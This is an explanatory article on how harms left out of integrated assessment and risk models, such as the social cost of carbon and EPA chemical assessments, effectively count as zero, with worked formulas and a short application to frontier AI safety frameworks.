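# Unquantified harms counted as zero in integrated assessment and risk models

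## How a missing harm becomes a zero

An integrated assessment model joins several fields in one calculation. The best-known ones, which deal with climate change, combine projections of population, income and emissions with a simplified model of the climate, an estimate of the losses that warming causes, and a rule for comparing losses in different years. Government agencies use the results in benefit-cost analysis, which compares the benefits of a decision with its costs, in money where possible. A regulator deciding whether a limit on methane leaks is worth the price of the equipment needs a figure for the harm the limit would prevent.

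No integrated assessment or risk model includes every harm. Some harms are left out because the data are too thin, some because no method exists to estimate them, and some because nobody thought of them. An impact category is one kind of harm or benefit with its own line in an assessment, such as deaths from heat. An omitted category is one that is real or plausible but has no number in the total. Omitting it has the same effect on the total as entering zero, although nobody estimated it at zero. This implicit zero can change the recommendation drawn from a model.

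### One tonne through four modules

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the net harm caused by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) splits the calculation into four modules.

The socioeconomic and emissions module projects population, income and emissions without the extra tonne to the year 2300. The climate module converts emissions into atmospheric gas concentrations, and those concentrations into temperatures. The damage module uses temperature, population and income to estimate the monetary value of the losses in each year. EPA ran three versions of the damage module and averaged the results. Two versions add up damage sector by sector, and the third uses a statistical summary of earlier studies.

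The discounting module then converts losses in future years into a value today. At a constant 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now has a present value of about $14; at 1.5 per cent it is about $23. (EPA's own rates vary over time, from starting points of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 per cent, so its arithmetic is less simple than this.)

In practice nobody traces a single tonne. Analysts run the model twice, once as a baseline and once with an extra pulse of emissions, and take the difference. In a comparison that the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) describes, the pulse was a billion tons of carbon, or 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, in the year 2020. Written out:

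social cost of carbon = sum over all years of [(damage with the pulse − damage without it) ÷ tonnes in the pulse] × discount factor for that year

The damage module produces everything in this formula except the discount factor and the size of the pulse, and it is where harms are left out. Its core is a damage function, an equation that converts a physical change, such as warming, into a loss of money or welfare. The equation can be very short. One example comes from DICE, a widely used model built by the economist William Nordhaus. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021), a hostile review of this literature, gives the model's 2018 damage function as D = 0.00227 × T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius and D is the share of world output lost. Three degrees of warming gives 0.00227 × 9, or about 2 per cent.

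An enumerative model estimates damage category by category and adds the results. For each category, modellers must first quantify the effect, which means giving it a number in any unit, such as deaths or hectares, and then monetise it, which means giving it a money value. The National Academies call the physical or social effects of climate change "impacts" and their monetised value "damages", and only damages enter the social cost of carbon.

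### A blank line in a sum

Suppose a model attributes $40 of harm per tonne to deaths from heat, $15 to lost crops and $5 to flooded coasts (the figures are invented), for a total of $60. If the modellers add a line for wildfire smoke but leave it empty, the total is still $60. It would also be $60 if a research team studied smoke for five years and concluded that it does no net harm. The total is therefore the same whether the harm from smoke is unknown or has been found to be zero.

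The National Academies wrote that in the three older models the US government then used, global damages were "a simple summation across sectors and regions", or across sectors alone in the case of DICE. EPA writes that the social cost of a greenhouse gas in principle covers all future effects, including conflict, migration and the loss of ecosystem services. But it acknowledges that limits on data and modelling keep some of these effects out, "implicitly assigning a value of zero to the omitted climate damages". EPA concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of cutting emissions, and it publishes a table of what it included.

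Leaving a harm out is in one respect worse than estimating it at zero, because an estimate comes with an error range. EPA used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, to show how uncertain its results are. An omitted harm contributes nothing in every run, so the spread of results reflects uncertainty only about the included harms. The simulation in effect treats the omitted ones as if their value were known to be exactly zero.

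A single equation for all damage has the same problem, but it is harder to see because the equation has no blank entry where a harm is missing. Modelers choose the coefficient, 0.00227 in the DICE example, guided by earlier estimates of particular harms. The National Academies traced the 2010 version of DICE back to estimates from 2000 for agriculture, health, energy and a few other sectors. Nordhaus later rescaled these with the help of literature surveys, but the details of the rescaling were not available. If the underlying studies omit a harm and nobody adjusts for it, the coefficient will be too small.

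A harm can arrive at its implicit zero by three routes:

- Nobody listed it. The assessment has no line for the harm, often because the scheme of categories came from somewhere else and had no place for it.
- Somebody listed it, but nobody quantified it. The line exists, perhaps with a plus or minus sign or a sentence of description, and holds no number.
- Somebody quantified it, but nobody monetised it. The assessment reports deaths, hectares or species, and a total in dollars cannot absorb them. This is the step at issue in EPA's 2026 decision on air pollution benefits.

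The remedy depends on how the harm came to be counted as zero. If nobody listed it, modellers need to search more thoroughly. If it was listed but never quantified, it needs research or, failing that, a judgement about its size. A harm that was measured in physical units but never given a monetary value is the easiest to fix because most of the work is done, although that value may be what people disagree about most.

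### The 87 per cent

An early example is Nordhaus (1991), *To Slow or Not to Slow*, which set out to find how much greenhouse gas it would pay to cut. Nordhaus needed a figure for the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which he assumed would cause 3 °C of warming. According to Keen and colleagues, his figure was the first numerical estimate by economists of how climate change would affect output.

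He sorted the US economy by its sensitivity to climate, using the national income accounts for 1981. Farming, forestry and fisheries, about 3 per cent of output, went into the most sensitive group. A moderately sensitive group, about 10 per cent, consisted of construction, water transport, energy and utilities, hotels and recreation, and the land-rent part of real estate. He put the rest, about 87 per cent, under the heading "negligible effect". This group consisted of manufacturing, mining, trade, finance, government and most other services. He reasoned that much modern work, such as heart surgery and making microprocessors, goes on in controlled surroundings.

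He then looked for numbers for the sensitive 13 per cent.

| Line in Nordhaus's estimate | Billions of 1981 dollars a year (minus = loss) |
|---|---|
| Farms | −10.6 to +9.7 |
| Electricity demand | −1.65 |
| Non-electric heating | +1.16 |
| Land lost to the sea | −1.55 |
| Protection of sheltered areas | −0.90 |
| Protection of open coasts | −2.84 |
| Forestry, fisheries | "small", of either sign |
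| Construction | a plus sign, no number |
| Water transport; water and sanitary services; hotels and recreation | no number |
| Total | −6.23 |

With the farm range at its midpoint, −0.45, the six lines with numbers add up to exactly −6.23. The lines without numbers added nothing. One of them, construction, was a benefit, because he expected longer spells of warm weather to help builders. The total came to 0.26 per cent of national income, which he rounded to a quarter of one per cent.

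The table had no row at all for human health, biological diversity, environmental quality or the amenities of daily life, because it was built on the national accounts, where these are not sectors. Nordhaus named these effects in his text. He added that he knew of no studies that pointed to major costs, and that one thorough study suggested large amenity benefits from warming.

A physical effect has to be estimated and then valued in dollars before it can enter the total, as the entry for lost land shows. EPA had estimated that the United States would lose around 4,000 square miles of land if sea level rose by 50 centimetres. That loss was valued at $1.55 billion a year. If the calculation had stopped at square miles, the loss would have added nothing to the total.

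He called the estimate of a quarter of one per cent "clearly incomplete" and suggested raising it to around 1 per cent to allow for unmeasured and unquantifiable factors, an adjustment he described as "purely ad hoc". His hunch was that the true effect would probably not exceed 2 per cent of output. In the middle case of 1 per cent, three quarters of the damage is therefore an allowance for what he could not measure. Quoting only the original estimate omits this allowance and makes it look as though he counted unmeasured harms as zero.

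That allowance changed the recommended policy. With only the identified damage, an extra ton of carbon does $1.83 of harm, and the paper recommends very little reduction in emissions; his schedule of costs implies a cut of 3 to 4 per cent. With the allowance, the harm rises to $7.33 a ton and the efficient cut to 11 per cent of all greenhouse gases. Both cases use the same discount rate, so the whole difference comes from replacing the zeros with a guess. His high case, a cut of about one third, shows the effect of the allowance less clearly, because it doubles the damage to 2 per cent and also stops discounting future damage relative to the growth of the economy. The second change accounts for most of the increase, since damage of 2 per cent gives only $14.65 a ton at the middle discount rate, against $66 in the high case.

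This framework had other weaknesses besides missing categories. An assessor who includes every category of harm can still get the shape of the damage function wrong. Many readers concluded from the framework and the later DICE models that modest controls on emissions are efficient. *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, a reassessment of the 1991 paper, used DICE to illustrate that strong controls become optimal once the model gives more weight to how growth responds to climate damage, how steeply damage rises with warming, and risk.

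The first step, the 87 per cent, has drawn the heaviest criticism. Keen and colleagues argue that Nordhaus confused exposure to the weather with exposure to the climate, since the supposedly unaffected activities have in common only that they happen indoors or underground. They object that wildfires and floods damage factories and offices as well as fields, that people cannot work indoors in places too hot to live in, and that manufacturing needs energy, crops and minerals from outside, so strain on power grids and farms also affects factories.

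The objection about inputs seems the strongest against the original paper, and it does not depend on extreme warming. Nordhaus wrote that he could find no major *direct* impacts on most of the economy over the next 50 to 75 years, which leaves the indirect ones unexamined. The point about uninhabitable places has less force here, because Keen and colleagues make it about warming of around 6 °C, twice what Nordhaus considered in 1991. The three objections give good reasons to think that the entry for 87 per cent of the economy should not be zero, but none supplies a replacement number.

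This zero also differs from the others in the paper. He had no estimate for hotels or water transport, and said so. For manufacturing and finance, he judged the effect negligible and gave a sentence or two of reasoning. His 1 per cent allowance was for unmeasured factors in general, with no share set aside for these sectors. Such judgements tend to last. Keen and colleagues count 11 of the 18 studies cited in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2014 chapter on economic sectors as repeating the enumerative method with the same industries left out. The chapter itself kept his division of sectors, describing manufacturing and services as largely not exposed to climate change, but by then the allowance had dropped out of the discussion.

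### The same zero outside climate economics

A similar problem occurs in toxicology. When regulators lack data on some aspect of a chemical, they use a default, a standard assumption that replaces the missing evidence. *Science and Decisions* (2009), the National Research Council's review of EPA's risk assessment methods, found that EPA states many of its defaults in guidelines but also follows some that no guideline contains. The review calls these "missing" or "implicit" defaults.

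When human studies and animal experiments on a chemical are both inadequate, EPA typically classifies the evidence as insufficient to judge whether the chemical causes cancer. Assessors then do not estimate how the chance of cancer changes with exposure (a dose-response assessment), and they give no figure for cancer risk. The National Research Council concluded that EPA treats such chemicals, with few exceptions, as though they pose "no risk of cancer worthy of regulatory attention". This conclusion applies only to cancer, and EPA may still set limits for the same chemical on the basis of other illnesses.

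Leaving a harm out still affects the decision in much the same way as counting it as zero. At a contaminated site, a fairly short list of well-studied chemicals tends to determine the whole assessment, and the committee wrote that those without enough data "carry no weight in decision-making". A manufacturer who replaces a known carcinogen with an unstudied substance therefore lowers the calculated cancer risk, whether or not the actual risk falls.

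The committee's list also includes a harm that goes uncounted even when the chemical is well studied. EPA's guidance acknowledged a concern about cancers that begin with exposure in the womb, but its default methods did not calculate that risk. The National Research Council recommended that EPA replace its implicit defaults with explicit ones, which would at least let others dispute them.

Assessments of advanced AI systems usually produce a verdict rather than a sum, but leaving out a harm can still affect the decision in the same way as counting it as zero. An AI developer's frontier safety framework is its published policy on which severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which the framework requires further safeguards. The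 developer tests the model, partly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It reports its tests and risk judgements in a system card, which it publishes with the model. The verdict is usually that the model falls below the threshold or that the safeguards are sufficient. If the framework does not track a risk, there is no threshold for it and no test result can trigger a safeguard. The developer then releases the model on the same terms as if somebody had looked for the risk and found nothing.

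## Working out which way an omission pushes the conclusion

An effect left unquantified counts as zero in the total. Whether this makes the total too low depends on what the missing values would be. How much the error matters depends on the kind of decision the total is used for.

### The error formula

Count each harm as a positive number and each benefit as a negative one. The true total then has two parts:

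true total = sum of included categories + sum of omitted categories

The model estimates only the included part. Subtracting the true total from the estimate gives

error = (errors in the included categories) − (sum of omitted categories)

If the included estimates are right on average, the first bracket averages out at zero:

expected error = −(expected sum of the omitted categories)

The estimate is therefore too low if the omitted effects add up to a net harm, and too high if they add up to a net benefit. Suppose the invented model from the previous section, with its total of $60 a tonne, omits wildfire smoke, a harm worth $20, and safer winter roads, a benefit worth $8. The omitted net harm is $12, so the estimate is $12 too low. If the benefit were worth $30, the estimate would be $10 too high, even though it would still leave out the harm from smoke. Naming ten omitted harms and one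 omitted benefit doesn't show that the total is too low, because the benefit may be larger than the ten harms combined.

Harms can also make each other worse, and a model that includes two harms separately may omit their combined effect. EPA acknowledges that none of its damage modules explicitly covers such interactions, and gives the example of farms and power stations competing for a shrinking water supply. A missing interaction is best treated as another omitted category with its own sign.

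The formula also applies to the costs of a policy. A benefit-cost analysis that leaves out a harmful side effect of the policy makes the policy look too good, and this can offset the effect of leaving out harms the policy would prevent.

### A yes-or-no decision

Suppose a regulator adopts a rule whenever its benefit exceeds its cost. The quantified benefit is $60 million, and including the omitted harms the rule would prevent raises it to $80 million (these figures are also invented). The regulator would adopt the rule at a cost of $50 million and reject it at $90 million, whether or not those harms were counted. The omission changes the decision only when the cost lies between $60 million and $80 million.

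The same holds in reverse. If the omitted effects are on balance benefits of the pollution, the full benefit of the rule might be $45 million, and the regulator would wrongly adopt it at any cost between $45 million and $60 million. A large omission can thus be harmless and a small one decisive, depending on how close the decision was. (Break-even analysis, which a later section covers, turns this around and calculates how large the missing effect would have to be.)

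### How much to abate

Many decisions are about quantity, such as how many tonnes of emissions to cut. Almost any omission changes the chosen amount, but a small omission makes the decision only slightly worse.

Let each tonne cut prevent d dollars of harm, however many tonnes are cut. Let the cost of the next tonne rise in a straight line, so that after a tonnes it is c × a. The total cost of cutting a tonnes is the area under that line, ca²/2, and the net gain is

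G(a) = da − ca²/2

The net gain is largest when cutting one more tonne costs as much as it saves, which happens when ca = d. The best cut is therefore a* = d/c, and its net gain is G* = d²/(2c).

Now suppose the model omits a share s of the damage. The regulator sees only (1 − s)d per tonne and cuts (1 − s)a*, so abatement falls short by exactly the share s. Each tonne still prevents d dollars of harm, whatever the model contains. Putting the smaller cut into the formula for net gain gives

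G = G* × [2(1 − s) − (1 − s)²] = G* × (1 − s²)

The loss is s², the square of the omitted share. A small omission causes little loss because the last cuts before the optimum are barely worth making. As the omission grows, the regulator also forgoes cuts that would have cost less per tonne.

The table's last column repeats the calculation for a marginal cost that rises with the square of the tonnes cut. All the figures are illustrative.

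| Share of damage omitted | Shortfall in abatement | Net gain lost | Net gain lost if costs climb more steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 37% |

(The shortfalls in the second column are for the straight-line case. With steeper costs they are smaller, 13 per cent instead of 25, for example.)

Nordhaus's 1991 middle case attributed three quarters of the damage to unmeasured harm. If that allowance was right, leaving it out would forfeit about 56 per cent of the attainable net gain, assuming a straight-line cost schedule. This is only a rough guide, because his own schedule was not quite straight.

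The formula also works for overestimates, where s is negative. An estimate 25 per cent above the truth loses the same 6.25 per cent, this time because the regulator cuts too much. An underestimate can at worst lead a regulator to do nothing and gain nothing, but an overestimate can cause a net loss. The net gain is zero when the estimate is twice the true damage, and beyond that the policy does more harm than good, which is a reason to care about omitted benefits too.

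It is reasonable to assume that each tonne of emissions does the same damage when assessing a single rule or a small country's cuts, which hardly alter the world's temperature, but not when assessing a worldwide programme large enough to change how much harm the next tonne does.

### Choosing between options

When an assessor only has to rank options, an omitted harm cancels out if it is the same for every option, but it can reverse the ranking if it differs. Suppose option A has $50 of measured harm and $10 of unmeasured harm, while option B has $40 and $30. Counting only measured harm makes B look better, although A does $10 less harm in total.

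Each greenhouse gas does some damage unrelated to warming, and that damage differs by gas. Carbon dioxide makes the ocean more acidic. Methane helps form ground-level ozone, which harms lungs and crops. Nitrous oxide destroys ozone in the stratosphere. EPA describes all three effects but includes none of them in its estimates. A government that uses those estimates to choose between cutting methane and cutting carbon dioxide therefore cannot assume that the omissions cancel out.

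Searching for the best option makes the problem worse. Imagine ten factory designs that each do $100 of harm in total, of which $100 is measured in the first design, $90 in the second, and so on down to $10 in the last. An engineer who minimises measured harm will pick the last design and report a 90 per cent improvement, although the total harm is the same. This can happen without anyone intending it, because any search for low measured harm will favour both options that reduce harm and options that shift it into unmeasured categories, and the score is no guide to which has happened. The manufacturer in the previous section who replaces a known carcinogen with an unstudied chemical gets a better score in the same way.

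How serious an omission is depends on whether the measured and unmeasured harms rise and fall together. Closing a coal plant reduces both its carbon dioxide emissions and any harm from its smoke that nobody has valued, so pursuing the measured target also reduces the unmeasured harm. Omissions are dangerous when a policy substitutes one harm for another, so that reducing one increases the other.

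### Passing a test in every category

Under a typical frontier safety framework, a model passes if every tracked risk is below its threshold.

Suppose there are five categories of severe risk, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being above its threshold. The developer assesses three of them and makes no mistakes. It gives a false all-clear if those three are below their thresholds and at least one of the other two is above. The first condition has a probability of 0.98³, or 0.941, and the second 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396, so the chance of a false all-clear is about 3.7 per cent. If the developer had assessed all five without mistakes, the chance would be zero.

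If dangerous abilities tend to arrive together, a pass in three categories is some evidence that the other two are safe, which lowers the chance of a false all-clear. But if the developer skipped those two because they were hard to assess, there may be little reason to assume only a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous ability in each. At 10 per cent each, the chance of a false all-clear is about 18 per cent.

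When a pass requires every category to stay within its own limit, the direction of the error from omitting a category is known in advance, unlike in a sum. A benefit in one category cannot offset an excess in another, so assessing one more category can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse.

### Why an unlikely harm can dominate a total

Leaving a harm out of a sum lowers the expected total by the harm's probability multiplied by the loss. A 90 per cent chance of losing $10 adds $9 to the expected total, and a 1 per cent chance of losing $5,000 adds $50. Leaving out a harm because it is improbable is therefore safe only if the loss has a known limit.

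The best-known argument about harms without such a limit comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He averaged 22 published studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and put the chance of more than 7 °C at about 5 per cent. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release from thawing soils, he settled on a 5 per cent chance of eventually passing 10 °C and a 1 per cent chance of passing 20 °C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but his main result, the "dismal theorem", does not depend on them.

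The theorem concerns the value today of one guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future. With today's consumption set at 1 and future consumption written as C, that value is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

where β discounts for time and η measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to the poor than to the rich. E stands for the average over all possible futures. The more likely and the deeper the disasters, the higher this value, because a guaranteed unit is worth most when people have almost nothing.

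If the growth of consumption (the logarithm of C) follows a normal distribution whose spread is known, the probability of disaster falls so fast towards the extremes that the average value of an extra unit of consumption is finite. But researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. As growth becomes more negative, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially while the probability falls only as a power, so the average is infinite.

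Weitzman kept E[M] finite by setting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to what society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, by analogy with the value economists place on reducing a person's risk of death. His theorem is that E[M] grows without limit as this value does, however many observations there are. In one of his examples, society sets the value at 1,000 times annual consumption and faces a catastrophe with a probability of about 0.5 per cent. With η at 2, it would give up about 83 per cent of its consumption to avoid the risk.

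The result holds only if the spread is unknown and beliefs held before seeing the data don't rule out very large spreads too firmly. People must also remain averse to risk at every level of consumption, however low, and there must be no limit on total damage known in advance.

That last condition excludes most omitted categories. The omitted loss from ski resorts, for example, cannot exceed the total value of skiing. Weitzman wrote that exposure is naturally limited when the uncertainty affects only a small part of a society's assets. He listed about half a dozen other potential catastrophes, including pandemics and "runaway computer systems", and thought each might deserve its own analysis. He estimated that a large asteroid strike in the next two centuries is about 10,000 times less likely than his 1 per cent climate disaster, and past collisions provide a good deal of evidence about the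 odds. He also asked how the extreme risks of warming compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, which again raises the question of omitted costs.

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion, and examined how widely it is relevant. He is right about the conditions, because the infinity disappears with thinner tails or a limit on how much worse extreme poverty can get. Weitzman had anticipated this and answered that an analyst can always remove the infinity by imposing a cap, but the result will then depend heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities.

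The technical dispute matters less for judging an omission than it seems, because both men accept that the answer can depend on assumptions about the tail. The theorem undermines a common excuse for leaving a disaster out, that its probability is tiny and poorly known. When the possible loss is open-ended, the poor knowledge is part of what makes the expected harm large. This doesn't justify entering an enormous number for every conceivable disaster.

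Tol (2022) raises a more empirical objection in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, which gathers 61 estimates from 33 studies, with ten times as many for warming beyond 3.2 °C as his earlier review. He argues that the former scarcity left room for speculation, citing Weitzman. He finds that researchers broadly agree on the order of magnitude, with a century of climate change doing no more damage than a 10 per cent fall in income. This is useful evidence about the harms the studies cover, but much weaker evidence about those they leave out. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks of climate change*, report wide acknowledgement that economic estimates omit some of the biggest risks.

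### Harms that strike when people are poor

Two omitted harms with the same average size can deserve different weights. Suppose the future is equally likely to be rich, with consumption of 2, or poor, with consumption of 1. One harm costs $20 in the rich future and nothing in the poor one, while the other costs $20 in the poor future and nothing in the rich one. Both average $10. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the rich as to the poor, so the harm in the poor future counts for twice as much. It counts for about 2.4 times as much if η is 1.24, the value that goes with EPA's middle discount rate, and 16 times as much if η is 4.

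EPA splits the social cost of a greenhouse gas into three terms to show this effect. Leaving out the discounting, they are

u′(E[c]) × E[m] + ½u‴(E[c]) × E[m] × Var(c) + Cov(u′(c), m)

Here c is consumption, m is the damage from an extra tonne, and u′(c) is the value of an extra dollar at that level of consumption. The first term is the expected damage. The second raises the value of preventing damage when future incomes are uncertain. The third is a covariance, which is positive if damage tends to be high when people are poor and negative if it tends to be high when they are rich.

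The covariance is probably negative for many familiar climate harms, because a richer world has more property to flood and is willing to pay more to prevent a death. EPA notes that ignoring this link between growth and damage can make estimates of the social cost of carbon too high.

Several of the missing categories probably work the other way, because they would make people poor. EPA's estimates leave out any lasting effect of climate damage on economic growth, as well as the feedback EPA describes in which conflict slows growth and slow growth leads to more conflict. If these harms are real, each dollar of them deserves more weight than a dollar of flooded property in a prosperous city. EPA also acknowledges that its values of η, between 1.02 and 1.42, may be too low to capture people's aversion to risk. Some researchers have suggested values between 2 and 10. But η also sets the discount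 rate in EPA's method, so raising it to reflect risk would also change the weight of future damage.

### Do omissions always understate harm?

EPA grants that including the omitted effects of climate change would raise its estimates in some cases and lower them in others, but it judges that the omissions together probably make the estimates too low. Critics have several reasons to doubt that judgment.

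Warming has benefits. Tol mentions lower winter heating bills, fewer deaths from cold and carbon dioxide fertilisation, in which plants grow faster because the air contains more of the gas. One study in his collection finds gains in manufacturing. He writes that researchers disagree about the sign of the overall impact, although his own central estimate is negative at every level of warming.

EPA's modules already count most of these benefits, and those benefits therefore don't support the critics. The modules subtract avoided cold deaths from heat deaths and include the fertilisation of crops. They also count heating as well as cooling, and in one module the overall effect on energy is a net benefit of $4 a tonne. EPA accepts that faster growth in wild ecosystems may be a further, unquantified benefit. But carbon dioxide also lowers the protein, iron and zinc in some crops and can worsen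 pollen allergies, and those effects are unquantified too.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, makes a stronger claim about fertilisation. In *Social Cost of Carbon*, Gae and Dayaratna (2025) write that models may vastly understate the effect. They re-ran one of EPA's modules on EPA's assumptions, and about 15 per cent of runs gave a social cost of carbon below zero, which would make an extra tonne of emissions beneficial on balance. The share rose to about 23 and 39 per cent with two published distributions that put climate sensitivity lower.

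If they are right about fertilisation, the error is in a line the model already includes. It belongs in the first bracket of the error formula, and we can't infer the sign of what is missing from it. Most of their reductions in the social cost of carbon come from other changes. For emissions in 2030 at EPA's middle discount rate, the lower climate sensitivities cut the average by 58 and 92 per cent, and ending the calculation in 2150 instead of 2300 cuts it by 65 per cent, from $233 to $81.

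Gae and Dayaratna defend the earlier end date by arguing that nobody can forecast growth and technology centuries ahead. That is a fair objection to the precision of the later figures. But stopping in 2150 replaces those uncertain figures with an implicit value of zero for all later damage, which is a large omission.

The critics have a stronger case on adaptation. People install air conditioning, build sea walls and switch crops, and a model that ignores this will overstate harm. Tol points out that many economic models take their estimate of lost labour productivity, one of the largest impacts, from a study that holds air conditioning constant. Leaving out adaptation can therefore inflate the estimate for an impact that appears to be fully counted.

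Assumptions about adaptation can also make an estimate of harm too low. EPA's coastal estimates assume that people on every stretch of coast foresee sea-level rise perfectly and always choose the cheapest defence. EPA cites evidence that actual investment falls well short of what such models predict. Whether adaptation makes an estimate too high or too low depends on what the modellers assumed, so an assessor has to check this line by line.

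Correcting an omission can cause double counting. Dietz and colleagues (2021), whose work EPA describes, estimated the extra damage from eight tipping points, thresholds beyond which a small push causes a large and often irreversible change. One is the loss of reflective ice and snow. EPA's climate module already reflects the warming from that loss, because its builders calibrated it to larger climate models that include the loss. Adding the full estimate to EPA's total would therefore count that warming twice. The correct addition is the estimated damage minus any part the total already includes.

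None of this settles whether the omitted effects of climate change are harmful on balance, but there is some direct evidence. Tol filled the gaps in eight studies with averages from studies that covered the missing sectors, and the total damage estimates rose by 63 per cent on average. Of the sectors he considered, only time use showed a benefit. This evidence carries some weight because Tol does not favour high estimates and his method would have counted benefits if the other studies had found them. The method cannot account for sectors that nobody has estimated.

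For those sectors the argument is indirect. Rising and colleagues note that cascading risks, thresholds and tipping points are especially hard to estimate, and that the effects of conflict, famine and poverty remain unclear. If researchers measure the gradual, predictable effects first, the unmeasured effects will include a disproportionate share of disasters. However, people who search for missing damages will mostly find damages, so their lists may leave out benefits. Rising and colleagues expect some social tipping points to be helpful, such as the rapid spread of a technology.

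The effects omitted from climate economics models are therefore probably harmful on balance. The evidence for this is good where researchers have estimated the missing effects, and weaker elsewhere. Other fields would need their own evidence, because a model that mostly omitted benefits, such as the benefit to construction that Nordhaus left unquantified, would overstate the harm.

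## Finding what a climate damage model leaves out

Analysts need to know what a model omits before they can work out whether the omissions make its total too high or too low. A coverage inventory is a table that takes a reference list of impacts and shows whether a model includes each one fully, partly or not at all. Making one takes a lot of reading but no new research.

### How to make a coverage inventory

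1. Find a list of impacts that somebody compiled without reference to the model. A list taken from the model's own documentation will make the model look complete.
2. Match each impact to an equation in the model. A useful test is whether the total would change if the impact became twice as severe.
3. Grade each impact as included, partly included or absent, and note whether it is likely to be a harm or a benefit.
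4. Record why each absent or partly included impact is missing.
5. Check for overlap, both among the missing impacts and between them and what the model already covers.

A list of climate harms from the natural sciences is a better check on a damage model than a list from economics, because the economic list will miss whatever economists have not studied. *The missing economic risks in assessments of climate change impacts* (DeFries, Edenhofer and colleagues, 2019) points to a mismatch in the 2014 summary report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel warned that physical effects carried a high to very high risk of "severe, widespread and irreversible impacts" by the end of the century, but it concluded little more about global economic losses than that they grow with temperature and are difficult to estimate.

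Matching impacts to equations is the slow part, because the studies behind a damage function often rest on older studies. In *Omitted Damages*, Howard (2014) traced fisheries through the three models that the US government then used: Nordhaus's DICE, FUND by Tol and David Anthoff, and PAGE by Chris Hope. The 1999 version of DICE put fisheries in a group of "other" market sectors and set damage to zero for every sector in that group except energy. Nordhaus and his co-author cited three earlier works for this, but Howard found that none of them explicitly discussed damage to fisheries. FUND had no equation for fisheries. Hope based PAGE's market damages largely on early versions of DICE and FUND, so PAGE left fisheries out too. The three models therefore appear to agree about fisheries, although none of them was based on any evidence about fish.

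(One of the three was Nordhaus's 1991 paper, whose table did at least list fisheries, though without a number.)

Impacts can easily overlap because they can be sorted by sector or by physical change. Howard's list contains both fisheries, a sector, and ocean acidification, a physical change that harms fisheries and other sectors. An assessor who later puts a value on each could count the same lost shellfish twice. Missing impacts can also overlap with included ones. None of the three models had an equation for transport, but their estimates of damage from storms and rising seas may already cover some flooded roads and ports.

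### Howard's inventory of 2014

Peter Howard was an economist at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, which ran the project with two environmental groups. In 2013 the US government had raised its central estimate of the social cost of carbon for 2015 from $24 to $37. Some politicians and industry groups called the new figure too high, but Howard argued that it was a lower bound.

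Howard listed the gaps under eleven headings: health, agriculture, oceans, forests, ecosystems, productivity and growth, water, transport, energy, catastrophes, and conflict. The health entries include Lyme disease and breathing problems caused by ozone, pollen, and wildfire smoke, and the agriculture entries include weeds, pests, and spikes in food prices. The sponsors wanted stronger climate policy, which is a reason to check the list, but Howard could cite Tol or the government's own working group for many of the gaps.

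He also explained why these impacts were missing, using a grid that Yohe and Tirpak published in 2008. The rows show how well scientists can predict the physical change, and the columns show how easily economists can value the result. Market damages are losses of things people buy and sell. Non-market damages are losses of things without a price, such as species. Socially contingent damages depend on how societies react, as with famine, migration and war.

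| Physical change | Market damages | Non-market damages | Socially contingent damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trends, such as average temperature | Included | Partly included | Absent |
| Changes known only within a range, such as droughts and storms | Partly included | Partly included | Absent |
| Abrupt changes, such as tipping points | Partly included | Absent | Absent |

The models were thus most complete where both the science and the valuation were easy. But Howard found that even in the top left cell, the models effectively ignored fisheries, energy supply, transport, communication and tourism. A grid like this helps an assessor guess where the gaps are, but the assessor still needs to check each impact.

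Howard called $37 a lower bound mainly because the models counted omitted impacts as zero and the available estimates of included impacts tended to cover only part of the harm. He also cited a general opinion among researchers that the omitted damages outweigh the omitted benefits.

This evidence doesn't establish that $37 is a lower bound, because some of the missing impacts may be benefits and some of the included estimates may be too high. Howard's list includes impacts that could be harmful or beneficial overall. Warming makes power stations harder to cool but opens up Arctic oil, and it floods ports and buckles rails but also reduces ice on roads and opens shorter shipping routes through the Arctic. His list does support the conclusion that $37 was probably too low, and his practical advice doesn't depend on the figure being a lower bound. He urged agencies to use it because counting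 some of the damage is better than counting none.

Howard's method failed on one model, the 2013 version of DICE. For that version, Nordhaus stopped adding up damages sector by sector and instead fitted a curve to the results of 13 earlier studies. Two of those studies left out non-market damages and another two left out market damages, so nobody could say which impacts the curve included. Howard advised the government to be wary of using it.

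### EPA's inventory of 2023

EPA replaced the three older models with the three damage modules described earlier. Two of them estimate damage sector by sector. These are DSCIM, from the Climate Impact Lab, and GIVE, from the research institute Resources for the Future. The third, the statistical summary, has the same drawback as the 2013 version of DICE, since nobody can split its total into categories.

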